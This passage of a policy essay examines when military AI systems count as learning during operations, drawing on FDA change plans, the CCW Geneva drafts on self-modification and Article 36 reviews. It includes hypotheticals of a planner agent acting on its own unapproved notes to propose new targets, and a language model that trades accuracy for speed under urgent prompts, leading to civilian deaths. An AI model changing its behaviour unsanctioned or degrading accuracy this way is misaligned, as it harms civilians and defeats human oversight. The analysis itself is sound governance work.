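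On this view, an agent's memory file is state because it isn't a set of weights. The planner's notes survive a shutdown, and they may outlast the weights if the unit installs a newer language model and keeps the old notes. The word "state" can therefore mislead, because it suggests something temporary, like a truck's position on a screen.

Designers largely choose where to draw the line between parameters and state. Some related questions have factual answers, such as whether a number survives a shutdown, what sets it, and how much it can alter the output. The best way to repair the view is probably to have developers list every number that can change in use and freeze everything else. EASA (2026) already counts configuration control, which means tracking exactly what a system consists of, as part of AI assurance. Testers would then have to judge each item on the list, rather than only check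 whether the weights changed.

### "Locked" is a different test

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, also distinguished fixed algorithms from changing ones. In a 2019 discussion paper, it called an algorithm "locked" if it gives the same result each time it receives the same input and doesn't change with use. A model with frozen weights can still give different results for the same input, so "frozen" doesn't mean the same thing as "locked", though people often treat the two as synonyms.

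A language model with frozen weights usually chooses its words partly by chance, so it is not locked, and the same question can get two different answers. The FAA's contrast between "fixed and deterministic algorithms" and those that keep learning also leaves out such a model, which is fixed but not deterministic. The compressed recogniser is the reverse case, since it has new weights but gives the same reports on the recorded video.

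Much depends on what counts as the input. If the planner's input is only the officer's question, the planner isn't locked, because its notes change the answer. If the notes are part of the input, it may be locked, once someone turns off the random choice of words. Taken to the extreme, even a drone that trains itself gives the same result for the same input. Call its factory weights *w*₀ and everything its camera has recorded so far *x*₁ to *x*ₜ. If its training involves no chance, its latest output is

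*y*ₜ = *F*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₜ; *w*₀)

where the function *F* includes the training procedure and never changes. Two drones with the same factory weights and the same video history would therefore give the same answer. The second half of the FDA's definition closes this loophole, since the drone does change with use. But then someone has to say which parts of the device must not change, and that leads back to the problem of separating parameters from state.

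### From locked algorithms to plans for change

When the FDA published that paper, the machine-learning devices it had authorised were typically locked. The drawback of its safeguard was that a manufacturer might have to apply again after improving a model with new patient data. The FDA therefore proposed that manufacturers describe future changes in their first application. In February 2020 it authorised Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart, together with such a plan. Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance on them for AI in December 2024.

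The FDA calls this a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes the intended changes, sets out how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The guidance allows for both changes that people make and changes that the software makes automatically. The FDA has thus moved from approving a single fixed algorithm towards approving a range of future versions, together with the tests each must pass.

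A plan for the reconnaissance drone might allow monthly retraining on new images of trucks if each version still finds 95% of the trucks and mistakes none of 500 test ambulances for one. If the plan only required each version to be at most one percentage point worse than the last, the drone could become twelve points worse in a year without breaking the rule, so each version should also have to meet a fixed standard. Testing more versions also makes it more likely that one just below the standard will pass by luck.

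Such plans suit foreseeable changes, such as a hospital buying a new scanner. An enemy chooses camouflage partly because the other side hasn't prepared for it, so the most urgent military updates may be those that no plan covers.

### What the view implies for the four kinds of change

On this view, an online update to a drone's weights is learning, even if the update is tiny and improves the drone. Its supporters would either forbid such updates or ask for evidence that the learning process itself is safe, as the FAA does for learning AI.

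Retraining between missions is not learning during operations. The weights change while the drone is on the ground, and the retrained recogniser is a new version that needs its own approval unless an already approved plan covers it. The ISO/IEC definition is less clear on this point, because the retraining happens during the operation phase.

On this view, on-board parameter adaptation is usually not learning either, because parameters such as a moving alarm threshold or a tracker's gain are settings rather than trained weights. It is learning if the parameters designated for adaptation are an adapter's weights. Whether updating normalisation statistics counts depends on how the engineers defined the model.

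On this view, in-context adaptation and agent memory are never learning, no matter how much the agent's behaviour changes. The planner that proposes a dusk flight because of its notes has the same weights it had on Monday morning, when it had no information about netted trucks, so it counts as the same product.

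## The view that learning means a change no human approved

The weights view does not cover the planner that keeps its own notes. Nobody decided that it should start proposing flights at dusk, and perhaps no officer has read the note that led it to do so. Many diplomats and humanitarian organisations therefore hold that a system learns during operations if it changes how it works without a person deciding that it should, wherever it stores the change. They regard a change that people decide on as the modification of a tool, even if it replaces every weight.

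### Responsibility and predictability

The argument from responsibility is based on the fact that international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, gives duties to people. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from UN talks in Geneva, states that IHL imposes obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines". Panama's delegate said in September 2026 that human control is necessary to establish who is legally responsible if an autonomous weapon commits a war crime, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an unofficial automatic transcript.

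Suppose an armed version of the reconnaissance drone updates its recogniser an hour after launch and then attacks a farmer's tractor. The state that launched it is still responsible, but a court trying an individual for a war crime usually has to establish what that person knew or intended. The commander knew how the drone behaved at take-off and the engineers knew the version they delivered, but none of them knew the version that attacked. If technicians had retrained the drone the night before, somebody would have chosen the images and somebody released the new version, and an investigator could ask both of them what they had checked.

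The argument from predictability is that a commander predicts what a weapon will do from what it did before, and past behaviour is no longer a basis for prediction if the weapon rewrites its own behaviour after launch. At the same session, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for IHL, said that the law doesn't necessarily demand direct control over the weapon. According to the United Nations transcript, it said that humans must control the weapon's effects "in the circumstances of a specific attack", so users have to be able to anticipate, direct and limit them. *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law* (2020), a law article, calls human control over effects "deeply embedded" in IHL and warns that weapons that can learn "may break this paradigm".

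The argument from responsibility is about who decided on a change, which is slightly different from what anyone could have known about it, the concern of the argument from predictability. A person can approve a change without understanding it, and a machine can make a change by itself that everyone foresaw, such as lowering a threshold in haze. The ICRC relies mostly on predictability, so it supports this view only in part.

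### China, the Political Declaration and the ICRC

In a 2018 working paper for the Geneva talks, China listed five basic characteristics of lethal autonomous weapons. The first four are that they are lethal, act without human intervention during the whole task, cannot be stopped once started, and kill regardless of conditions and targets. The fifth is "evolution", which means that the weapon learns autonomously by interacting with its environment and expands its functions and capabilities beyond human expectations. In 2022 China used much the same list to describe "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. It called others acceptable if they comply with IHL and people always control them and can suspend them at any time.

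The evolution criterion is narrower than autonomous learning, because a weapon must also expand its functions. A drone that trains itself to recognise trucks under netting has learned autonomously, but it still does the same job, so it has hardly expanded its functions. The same is true of a drone that trains itself badly and starts mistaking ambulances for trucks. China also seems to require all five characteristics together, including that the weapon can't be switched off, which few armies would want. If so, a weapon that meets the evolution criterion but can be switched off wouldn't count as unacceptable.

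The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, is more permissive and doesn't call for a person to approve each change. More than fifty states have endorsed it, though it isn't legally binding. Under the declaration, states should make sure, for example by monitoring, that critical safety features of "self-learning or continuously updating" military AI have not degraded. This closely follows the American directive's rule on changes after operational testing. The declaration also puts a system that teaches itself in the same category as one that its maker keeps updating, while the approval view treats the two as opposites.

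Since 2021 the ICRC has called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. In August 2026, its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* urged states to keep a draft ban on using autonomous weapons when their effects in an attack cannot be anticipated and limited as international humanitarian law requires. It also defended draft requirements of predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. For rules that go beyond existing law, it refers to the ICRC's December 2025 position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*. A frozen weapon can fail the ICRC's test if its users cannot predict what its recogniser will do in a new town, while a weapon that adjusts itself could in principle pass if its users can foresee how far the adjustments will go.

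### The Geneva clause on self-modification

States have come closest to writing this view into an international text in talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). From 2024 to 2026, a group of governmental experts worked on "a set of elements of an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). The group decided by consensus, so any one of the treaty's 128 parties could block the result. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, repeatedly revised a common draft known as the rolling text.

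Under the version of 18 December 2025, states should ensure that a weapon's mission parameters "cannot significantly be modified by the system without human intervention". This includes modification "through real-time machine learning". The clause applies only to weapon systems that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention, so it covers neither the unarmed drone nor the planner. It is one of several measures that states "should", rather than must, take. A separate clause deals with legal review of modifications.

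Objections came within weeks. Acheson (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, reported that some observers at an online meeting on 28 January were concerned about the machine-learning language, including the word "significantly". Observers include states outside the treaty and civil society groups. Their concern is understandable, because significant changes have to be separated from insignificant ones before any person sees them, and in flight only the weapon's own software can do that. Small changes can also add up. Fifteen cuts of 0.01 would lower a drone's threshold from 0.80 to 0.65.

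The chair circulated a draft final report in July. Human Rights Watch's statement of 1 September, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), described one of the draft's measures as an assurance that "only a human can change the system's target and mission parameters". That is stronger than the December rule, but the wording comes from a supporter's summary, not from the draft.

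By then the chair had proposed new language. Delegates' comments show that it would have barred a system from modifying its parameters "unless such modification is executed or authorized by a human". Denmark welcomed the removal of the words "while active in an operational context". Without them, the clause could also cover a weapon that retrains itself overnight in its hangar.

Israel wanted to replace the requirement for human authorisation with a ban on modifications "in a way that would violate IHL". It argued that a system could lawfully update itself within predefined legal and technical limits without anyone being involved at the time. This proposal is attractive because it prohibits only changes that do harm. But weapons must comply with IHL anyway, so the new wording would add little, and people might not learn that a modification was unlawful until the weapon had attacked somebody.

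According to the United Nations transcript of the interpreter's words, China feared that the clause would prevent anyone from changing a weapon's parameters after activation and rule out reliable human authorisation. This reading is puzzling because the clause explicitly exempts authorised changes, though problems with the transcript may partly explain it. The worry is the opposite of the one in China's 2018 paper, but the two positions are compatible. China can oppose weapons that develop beyond human expectations and also want commanders to be free to authorise changes during a mission.

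On 3 September the chair introduced another draft. According to that day's United Nations transcript, he explained that the text now used "material" throughout because words such as "substantially" were unhelpfully ambiguous. He was discussing paragraph 37(d), which, judging by the order of the subparagraphs, was the clause on self-modification. "Material" is an improvement because it usually refers to a change's consequences more than its size, and a tiny change in the weights can make a system identify an ambulance as a target. Applying the term still requires someone to find out what a change's consequences are.

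The group adopted its report by consensus, officially on Friday 4 September but actually in the early hours of Saturday. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says that Russia, the United States and others weakened the text. The cuts included the references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability that the ICRC had defended. Human Rights Watch doesn't list the machine-learning phrase among the cuts, but that doesn't prove it survived. Anyone relying on the phrase should check the final report, which UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

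Turkey's statement shortly before the adoption suggests that the clause had become paragraph 36(d) by then. According to the United Nations transcript, Turkey stated for the record that this paragraph doesn't rule out autonomous functions within "mission parameters previously authorized by a human being", including for self-protection and navigation. It added that the text's references to control and human judgment shouldn't be read as requiring constant direct human control. Turkey's reading doesn't bind other states, but it shows how a state can accept the paragraph and still give its weapons considerable autonomy.

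The clause has no legal force so far. Anews reported that at the treaty's Review Conference, which ended on 21 November 2026, states gave a group of experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. According to Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, some delegations refused to "negotiate", and the conference settled on "develop". A majority had wanted binding rules, but the United States and Russia opposed them. The ICRC regretted the outcome and repeated its call for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons.

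### What is a mission parameter?

The December text doesn't define "mission parameters". An engineer would call any adjustable number in the system a parameter, but a commander is more likely to take the mission's parameters to be the limits in the order, such as which targets to attack, where and until when. The obvious candidates are the limits that states are separately asked to set in the same draft, on the types of targets, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements. A weapon that extended its own search area by ten kilometres would clearly have modified a mission parameter.

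A target profile is the description that a weapon matches against what its sensors detect, for example a vehicle of a certain length with a hot engine. It ought to count because it determines what the weapon attacks, and Human Rights Watch's phrase "target and mission parameters" also suggests that it does. But people can describe a target at different levels of detail. On 4 September the chair distinguished a specific group of targets chosen by personnel, such as a particular formation, from a category within which the system selects targets. If an armed drone is ordered to attack one formation and attacks trucks elsewhere, it has departed from its mission on any reading. If it is ordered to attack "military trucks" and changes the profile it uses to identify them, it may attack different vehicles under the same order.

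A recognition threshold raises the same difficulty more clearly. Lowering it from 0.80 to 0.68 exposes every vehicle that scores between those values to attack, which may matter more to the people on the ground than an extra kilometre of search area. On a narrow reading, though, the weapon may change the threshold freely, because no commander's order specifies the number and it is therefore a technical setting.

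The machine-learning phrase favours the broader reading. Training an image recogniser changes which objects the system takes for targets, not the coordinates of a search area or the time at which a mission ends. If mission parameters were only the limits in the order, a recogniser could hardly ever modify them by learning, and the phrase would rarely apply. It could still apply to a system that learns to plan its own routes and search areas, so the argument isn't conclusive. But a final text without the phrase would make the narrow reading easier to defend, and a state could then let a weapon retrain its recogniser in flight and say that the mission parameters hadn't changed.

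An agent's notes look even less like parameters, but they can have the same effect as a lower threshold. Suppose a weapon's software combines the camera image with an estimate of how common trucks are in the area. In odds form, the calculation is

odds after seeing the image = odds beforehand × strength of the evidence

A weapon is set to attack when the probability that an object is a truck reaches 80%. It detects a blurred shape that is four times as likely to appear if the object is a truck as if it isn't. Where one object in five is a truck, the odds before seeing the shape are 1 to 4. Multiplying by 4 gives even odds, or a probability of 50%, so the weapon holds its fire. Then a software agent on board records that half the objects along the northern tree line after dark are trucks. The starting odds become 1 to 1, the same shape raises them to 4 to 1, or 80%, and the weapon attacks.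 The software's own note is the only change, since the image, the weights and the threshold are the same as before.

### What counts as human intervention?

The strictest version of this view requires a person to approve each change before it takes effect. A drone that updates its weights once a second would need 7,200 approvals in a two-hour flight, and nobody could assess them all. The operator would either approve the requests without assessing them or turn the function off. Singapore's delegate raised a similar problem with a different proposal, that people should keep the capacity to give effect to their judgement throughout the operation. He objected that in air defence, threats arrive within seconds and a person is unlikely to be able to intervene meaningfully. A rule of approving every change would face the same objection.

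Under the loosest interpretation, a person intervenes by switching the adaptation on. Israel's delegate said that people can exercise judgement through system design, operational parameters, mission planning and activation, without continuous supervision. That is reasonable for many functions, but if it were applied to learning, the clause would prohibit almost nothing, because somebody always switches the weapon on.

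A person can authorise a range of changes in advance, but the value of that approval depends on whether they can know what the range contains. A commander who lets a threshold move between 0.65 and 0.80 in steps of 0.01 has authorised sixteen settings, and testers can try all of them. If the commander instead lets a recogniser with 25 million weights train itself, they have approved a procedure with little idea of what it will produce. Even if each weight could only go up or down by one fixed step, the number of possible results would have more than seven million digits.

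Pakistan's delegate gave a good reason not to accept every advance authorisation. He was discussing a neighbouring paragraph, which required people to determine beforehand that the use of a weapon would comply with IHL. He warned that a state could fulfil this duty by making the determination in good faith, regardless of its ability to constrain the weapon afterwards. He distinguished care, "a standard of conduct", from capacity, "an ability to act". A commander who carefully reads the manual before switching on a self-training drone has shown care but may still lack the capacity to undo a bad update.

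Norway's delegate added that a decision before activation isn't always enough, because the duty of constant care can require people to reassess an attack when circumstances change. He also wanted the text to mention a limit on the number of engagements before "some kind of reauthorization". Such a limit could also make it practical for people to approve adaptations. A weapon might adapt during one engagement, then return to its original settings until a person had reviewed the change and decided whether to keep it. This wouldn't protect anyone from a mistaken adaptation during the first engagement, but it would stop the mistake from carrying over to later ones.

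A more basic objection to making approval decisive is that a strict rule would also prohibit changes that make a weapon more cautious. An armed drone might detect heavy haze and raise the level of confidence it requires before attacking. No human approved that change, so if it is material, the rule prohibits it just as it would prohibit a change that made the drone more aggressive. An exception for changes that can only make a weapon hold its fire seems sensible, though someone would have to check that they do only that. A higher threshold makes the drone attack fewer vehicles, but by itself it doesn't guarantee that a larger share of the vehicles attacked are intended targets.

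### Which changes need a person's decision

An online weight update is the clearest case of learning under this view, because the machine selects the example, labels it and changes its own weights without a human approving the change. The update would not count as learning only if switching the function on counted as approving every later update.

Taken literally, this view means that on-board parameter adaptation is also learning, because nobody decided on Monday evening that the threshold should drop to 0.68. Most supporters would probably accept the drop if a person had knowingly authorised the range of values, and Turkey's reading of the Geneva clause allows for this.

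On this view, whether in-context adaptation counts as learning depends on who supplied the context. When the officer tells the planner that trucks are hiding along the tree line, a person has decided to change what the planner does, so it isn't learning. If the planner writes its own note and acts on it the next day, no human has approved the change, and it counts as learning even though the weights are frozen. If an officer read the notes each evening and deleted the doubtful ones before the planner could use any of them, the remaining notes would be approved changes. Incoming documents complicate the view, because an enemy could plant a false report to change the planner's behaviour. A human would have chosen that change too, so the view has to require approval from someone with the authority to give it.

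On this view, retraining between missions isn't learning, however much the system changes. The December text of the Geneva clause covers modifications "by the system", but the technicians made the change on Monday night. They can explain what they did, and a commander can refuse the new version. If the unit automated the process, so that each evening's video produced new weights by morning without anyone approving them, the view would count it as learning.

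Some observers at the January meeting were concerned about what happens after people approve a change. They said that AI systems are continuously updated, and that the text should specify that modifications must lead to new training and technical support. This concern applies even when a system is retrained carefully, because an operator who learned to distrust version 4.2 near farm buildings may not know what to distrust in version 4.3. It is a separate question whether a person's approval of the new version is enough to keep the earlier tests and legal review valid.

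## The view that learning means a change with legal consequences

When technicians load version 4.3 onto the twelve drones, a commander's signature shows who accepted the change, but not whether the lawyers' conclusions about version 4.2 still hold. Some lawyers therefore count a system as having learned if its behaviour has changed since the last legal review in a way that could alter the reviewer's answer, regardless of whether its weights changed or who made the change. In this sense, an armed drone may have learned if it keeps its weights and lowers one threshold, but not if it replaces all its weights and still attacks the same things in the same circumstances.

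### When an old weapon becomes new

Article 36 applies to "new" weapons, means and methods of warfare, so lawyers have had to decide when a modified weapon counts as new. The ICRC's 2006 guide to legal reviews includes any existing weapon "modified in a way that alters its function". It also includes a weapon modified after passing a review, which, read literally, would cover even a change as minor as repainting. The British defence ministry requires a further review after "any change in a systems' use or capability". Under that rule, moving a drone from the desert to a town could require a review even if the drone itself stayed the same.

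Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, argues that an existing weapon counts as new only after a material change, and that states therefore don't have to review AI weapons continuously. In his examples, software that defends a state's own networks needs a new review if the state modifies it to pursue attackers into theirs, but an AI-enabled drone doesn't need one if engineers make it smaller and lighter to save fuel. Australia, by contrast, plans to extend its reviews of autonomous weapons across their whole life, including their time in service.

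Both examples are easy because people made the changes and could explain their purpose. Buchan accepts that a system capable of machine learning may start behaving unlawfully after it has been tested. If engineers can't convince the reviewers that it is predictable, he suggests strict conditions, such as limiting it to defence, to stable surroundings or to direct human control. But there is no obvious reason to treat a modification differently because the weapon made it, since the danger to an ambulance crew is the same whether a technician or the weapon changed the recogniser.

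This view also covers more systems than the American directive, which leaves out the unarmed drone and the planner. Article 36 applies to "means" of warfare, and Buchan includes software that helps people choose targets, such as Israel's Lavender and Gospel. These propose people and buildings for attack, though officers make the final decisions. He excludes software that only maps terrain or helps a ship navigate. On his reading, the reconnaissance drone becomes a means of warfare once its reports guide attacks, and the planner probably is one too. The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, so its lawyers could reach a different answer.

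The view is an odd definition of learning. A drone needs a new review if mechanics fit a bigger warhead, but nobody would say the drone had learned. Buchan adds that a state must review a weapon again when the state's own legal obligations change, for example because it joins a treaty. In that case, the weapon may not have changed. The view makes more sense as a way to sort changes by whether they matter legally.

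### Better means to the same end

One argument for sorting changes in this way distinguishes optimisation from modification. A system optimises when it finds a better way to pursue a fixed goal, and it modifies its behaviour when it goes beyond that. Suppose a weapon's task is to locate and shoot targets. It first aims straight at a moving truck and misses, then learns to aim slightly ahead, adjusting the direction and timing of its shot to the truck's distance and speed. Nobody could have predicted exactly how it would aim, but its task is still to locate and shoot targets.

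However, a weapon's risk to civilians can change even if its goal doesn't. Suppose the weapon makes 100 attacks on open roads and destroys 60 trucks, with civilians close by in two of the attacks. It then detects that trucks slow down at village crossings and starts waiting for them there. Its next 100 attacks destroy 80 trucks, with civilians close by in 30. The weapon is achieving the same goal more often, but a lawyer would want to know about the new behavior immediately.

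The argument deals with this by putting a legal limit on optimisation. An improvement needs a new review if it increases the risk of behaviour that the law prohibits. The weapon is not allowed to learn to attack closer to civilians than the first review assumed, even if that would destroy more trucks. If what it learns creates a greater or different kind of risk to civilians, people have to reconsider whether the state is taking all feasible precautions. This limit is sensible, but with it the distinction between optimisation and modification adds little, because the change in legal risk determines whether the weapon needs a review.

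The limit also depends on how well the weapon recognises civilians. Suppose engineers program it not to attack within 100 metres of anyone it classifies as a civilian. If it later learns to classify farm workers as soldiers, it will attack next to them, and its records will show that it always obeyed the limit.

William Boothby, a British expert on weapons law, suggested in 2018 that it would be legally and ethically acceptable for a weapon to learn to detect civilians and other protected people more reliably, but not to learn to loosen constraints set to reflect targeting law. For changes between these two, he wanted tests to establish how the learning is limited and whether all its possible outcomes comply with the law. Judging changes by their direction avoids an awkward result of the approval view, which could prohibit a drone from becoming more cautious simply because nobody authorised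 the change.

A single update can reduce some mistakes and add others, though. Suppose an armed drone attacks ten ambulances and no school buses in a simulated month of fighting. After it updates itself, it attacks two ambulances and three school buses. Total mistakes have halved, but children on buses now face a danger that the reviewer never considered. Because the same weights produce both effects, nobody can simply keep the improvement and reject the rest. Boothby would presumably send this update for testing, but testing every possible outcome of learning isn't feasible for a large recogniser.

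### Reviews that look ahead

Some lawyers and engineers propose that a weapon that learns should undergo further Article 36 reviews after it enters service. To complete the review before anyone uses the weapon, the reviewer would have to foresee every event that could cause it to change, how its software would respond, and whether the resulting behaviour would be lawful. That may be possible for a system with very little room to learn, but for most others the enemy's choices alone create too many possibilities to test.

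A serious objection to this is that Article 36 is a preventive duty. If lawyers examine on Friday what a weapon learned on Monday, it may already have attacked people for four days in ways no reviewer had considered.

The reply is to make every review look ahead. Let *B* be the weapon's present behaviours, *R* the further behaviours that it could reasonably learn before the next review, and *L* the lawful behaviours. At each review, the lawyers have to be sufficiently confident that

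*B* ∪ *R* ⊆ *L*

which means that everything in *B* and *R* together also belongs to *L*. If they are right every time, no behaviour reaches the battlefield without a prior review, and the series of reviews together satisfies Article 36. This requires engineers to limit how much the weapon can learn between reviews, for example with run-time assurance, in which a simple monitor overrides the learning component when it leaves set limits.

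The legal judgement then includes the date of the next review. Suppose an armed drone has a threshold of 0.80, and tests show that its use is lawful down to 0.70. If the drone can move the threshold by at most 0.01 a day, the next review is due within ten days. If it can move the threshold by at most 0.05 a day, the review is due within two.

Shorter intervals also make the forecast easier, because an enemy's actions are easier to predict for next week than for next year. But they help much less with a recogniser that trains itself, since nobody has a comparable limit on how fast its behaviour can change. One training step might make it treat a whole class of civilian vehicles as targets. If reviewers can't rule that out for the next hour, weekly reviews won't meet the condition either.

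### The Geneva clause on reviewing modifications

Alongside its clause on self-modification, the December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS talks in Geneva contains a clause that closely matches this view. It says states should review developments or modifications that have "a significant impact" on how an existing weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its anticipated effects. The clause doesn't mention weights and applies whoever or whatever makes the modification, so it covers careful retraining by technicians as well as an update that a weapon makes in flight. But the review covers only compliance with international humanitarian law, which makes it narrower than a review under Article 36.

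In September 2026, delegates disagreed about how large an impact should trigger a review. By then they were discussing the word "substantial", and according to the United Nations transcript, Mexico shared the concerns of Belgium and others about it. The United Kingdom proposed "material impact" because weapons reviewers are more familiar with that standard, and Mozambique also thought "material" would be clearer.

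Ukraine opposed suggestions to drop the clause or merge it with the general duty to review new weapons. It called the clause an important safeguard and wanted the text to keep the distinction between new and existing systems. Peru also wanted to keep it, and asked the chair to delete the words "as appropriate" from the start of the paragraph so that nobody could read them as a retreat from existing duties to conduct reviews.

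The chair soon adopted "material" throughout his draft, but what happened to this clause is less clear. The December draft had used "should". According to the United Nations transcript, Turkey said shortly before the group adopted its report that legal reviews were in paragraph 37, and it listed that paragraph among those that use "must". Turkey isn't a party to Additional Protocol I, and it said that each state would conduct these reviews according to its own existing obligations. So "must" may add little for states in Turkey's position.

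Turkey didn't refer specifically to modified weapons. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting, records Austria's complaint the following week that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that the text had lost important paragraphs. Legal reviews remained in the text in some form, but the wording on modifications may have been removed.

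### Finding out whether a review is due

A lawyer can't tell whether a change is material until somebody has measured what changed. This is harder with software, whose changes can be gradual and invisible. In *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, Kwik (2025) discusses the worry that continued learning could make a legal review "invalid immediately upon the use of the system". He thinks people often overstate this worry, because changing individual weights doesn't fundamentally alter how a model behaves. But he agrees that it's unclear when a gradual shift in the weights triggers a new review.

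Suppose an armed drone mistook one ambulance in 1,000 for a military truck when lawyers approved it. After updating itself several times, it mistakes three in 1,000. Tripling the risk to ambulances is surely a material change. Technicians test the drone on recordings of 500 ambulances and send it for a new legal review if it makes any mistakes. The changed drone has a 0.997⁵⁰⁰, or about 22%, chance of making none and avoiding a review it needs. An unchanged drone has about a 39% chance of making at least one and being sent for a review it doesn't need.

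A larger test only partly solves the problem. To rule out an error rate of three in 1,000 with 95% confidence, technicians have to test the drone on about 1,000 ambulances without it making a mistake. But the original drone, which the lawyers approved, would fail that test about 63% of the time. Technicians would need a still larger sample to distinguish the two drones reliably, and a drone that keeps learning might change again before they finished.

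Supporters of this view can have technicians test the model whenever its fingerprint shows that the weights have changed, and have lawyers do a new review if the tests reveal a legally relevant difference. This is probably the most practical way to combine the two views. Changes to settings and stored notes would also have to trigger the tests.

A weapon could also report its own learning, and researchers have worked on automated tests for this purpose. These reports would be useful for things the weapon can measure, such as the distance at which it now opens fire. They would be much less useful for mistakes it can't detect. For example, a drone that misidentifies ambulances as trucks will report that it attacked trucks.

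The legal work multiplies if each copy learns separately. Suppose the twelve drones train themselves on different sectors of the front and one legal team takes ten days to review each drone. A single round takes 120 days, so the first drone will have been learning for almost four months when its turn comes again. The lawyers could instead approve one set of limits for all twelve and check only that each drone stays within them. The unit could also combine the updates into one model for the lawyers to review, but that would be close to ordinary retraining between missions.

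One problem with legal reviews in the field is who would do them. Buchan notes that even battlefield commanders can carry out legal reviews, probably with their legal advisers. For a complex AI system, however, they may lack the technical knowledge and have no practical way to consult the engineers. A legal adviser near the front could easily notice that a unit had started using its drones over a town, but would need laboratory tests, or many errors in use, to notice that the recogniser now confuses two kinds of vehicle.

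### Harm from a system that hasn't changed

Waiting for a change can also be a mistake. Kwik's Asser Institute paper describes two hypothetical cases. In one, drones kill several civilians during a month-long operation because they misread a pattern in the local clothing from a particular angle. Testers had included the region's usual clothing but missed that angle. In the other, officers use a language model to help analyse targets. Under pressure, they phrase their requests urgently, and the model favours speed over accuracy as a result. Many of the targets they approve turn out to be civilians.

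Kwik points out that neither system changed. The drones had the flaw from the beginning, and the language model could always detect urgency and respond to it. Only people's knowledge of the systems changed. Most rules require a repeat review only when a system is modified, so they would not require one in either case.

The view doesn't cover these cases, because a review can be wrong about a weapon's behaviour even if that behaviour never changes afterwards. Belgium's rule handles them better because it requires a new evaluation if relevant information becomes available after the first one, whether or not anyone has modified the weapon.

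Kwik proposes a similar process on a larger scale, which he calls iterative assessment. Lawyers would treat every approval as provisional, continue their reviews after the system enters service, and revise their conclusions as soon as new evidence required it. Armed forces would collect that evidence rather than wait for complaints. In the drone case, a reviewer might ban the drones from regions where people commonly wear such patterns. In the language-model case, Kwik thinks withdrawing the approval altogether would be reasonable, because a model that responds to urgency may also respond to other moods.

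He also wants units to share reports with each other and with their headquarters. A platoon that sees one mistaken attack may dismiss it as a freak accident, while a headquarters with reports from five platoons may notice that the mistake keeps happening. A formal review would probably take longer than the month in which the civilians died, but with shared reports, commanders could stop using the drones near civilians before engineers had found out which pattern and angle caused the mistakes.

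Iterative assessment can't protect the first victims, and Kwik doesn't claim it can. He presents repeat reviews after adoption as a proposal for future law, because the wording of Article 36 doesn't clearly require them. They would be expensive, especially for states with few resources, and armed forces would have to get better at counting civilian harm. Kwik notes that most assessments after an attack focus on whether it achieved its military objective, so the evidence a reviewer needs often doesn't exist.

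### When each kind of change counts

On this view, an online weight update counts as learning if it changes what a weapon attacks or how much danger civilians face. An update that only helps the weapon hit the same targets in the same places doesn't count, even though the machine changed its own weights. Since nobody knows in advance which kind an update will be, it is safer to assume that it needs a review until tests show otherwise.

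Under this view, on-board parameter adaptation often doesn't count as learning. A drone that corrects its steering for a crosswind does so without anyone's approval, but the correction gives a reviewer no reason to look at the drone again. A moving recognition threshold also doesn't count while it stays within the range the review covered, but it does if it drops below that range and exposes more civilian vehicles to attack.

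In-context adaptation and agent memory can count as learning even though the weights stay the same. Suppose the planner's proposals guide attacks, and it writes a note that white vans near the tree line usually carry ammunition, then starts proposing white vans as targets. The danger to local drivers has changed, just as it would have if an officer had typed the note. The approval view treats these two cases differently, but on this view both count as learning unless the review already covered such instructions and notes.

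Retraining between missions can also count as learning, however carefully people approve it. If technicians retrain an armed drone for a new camera and it makes the same decisions and mistakes as before, replacing its weights has no legal consequence. But if they teach it to find trucks under netting and it also begins to mistake covered market stalls for trucks, the people at the market face a risk that the last review didn't consider. A lawyer then has to review the new version, even if the commander signed for it after an honest check.

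## Does fixing the weights fix the behaviour of a language-model agent?

The three views disagree most about the planner that keeps its own notes, because its behaviour can change while its weights stay fixed. This disagreement matters because experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that notes can have a large effect, which isn't always an improvement.

### How a fixed model picks up a new rule

A language model with fixed weights gives different outputs for different contexts, just as a calculator gives different answers to different sums. But if the context contains examples of a task, the model can also apply the rule behind them.

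Even a simple formula can do this. Suppose every *y* is the same unknown multiple *a* of *x*. The least-squares method estimates *a* from example pairs:

*a* = Σ*xᵢyᵢ* / Σ*xᵢ*²

From the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), the formula gives 10/5 = 2, so the prediction for *x* = 5 is 10. From the pairs (1, 3) and (2, 6), it gives 15/5 = 3, so the prediction is 15. The formula is the same in both cases, but its prediction for the same *x* changes because the examples are different.

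*What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) describes a harder version of this test for a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models. For each problem, the researchers drew 20 unknown multipliers at random. After training on many such problems, the transformer could read examples from a new one and predict the next answer about as accurately as least squares, the best possible method for this problem. Its weights did not change between new problems.

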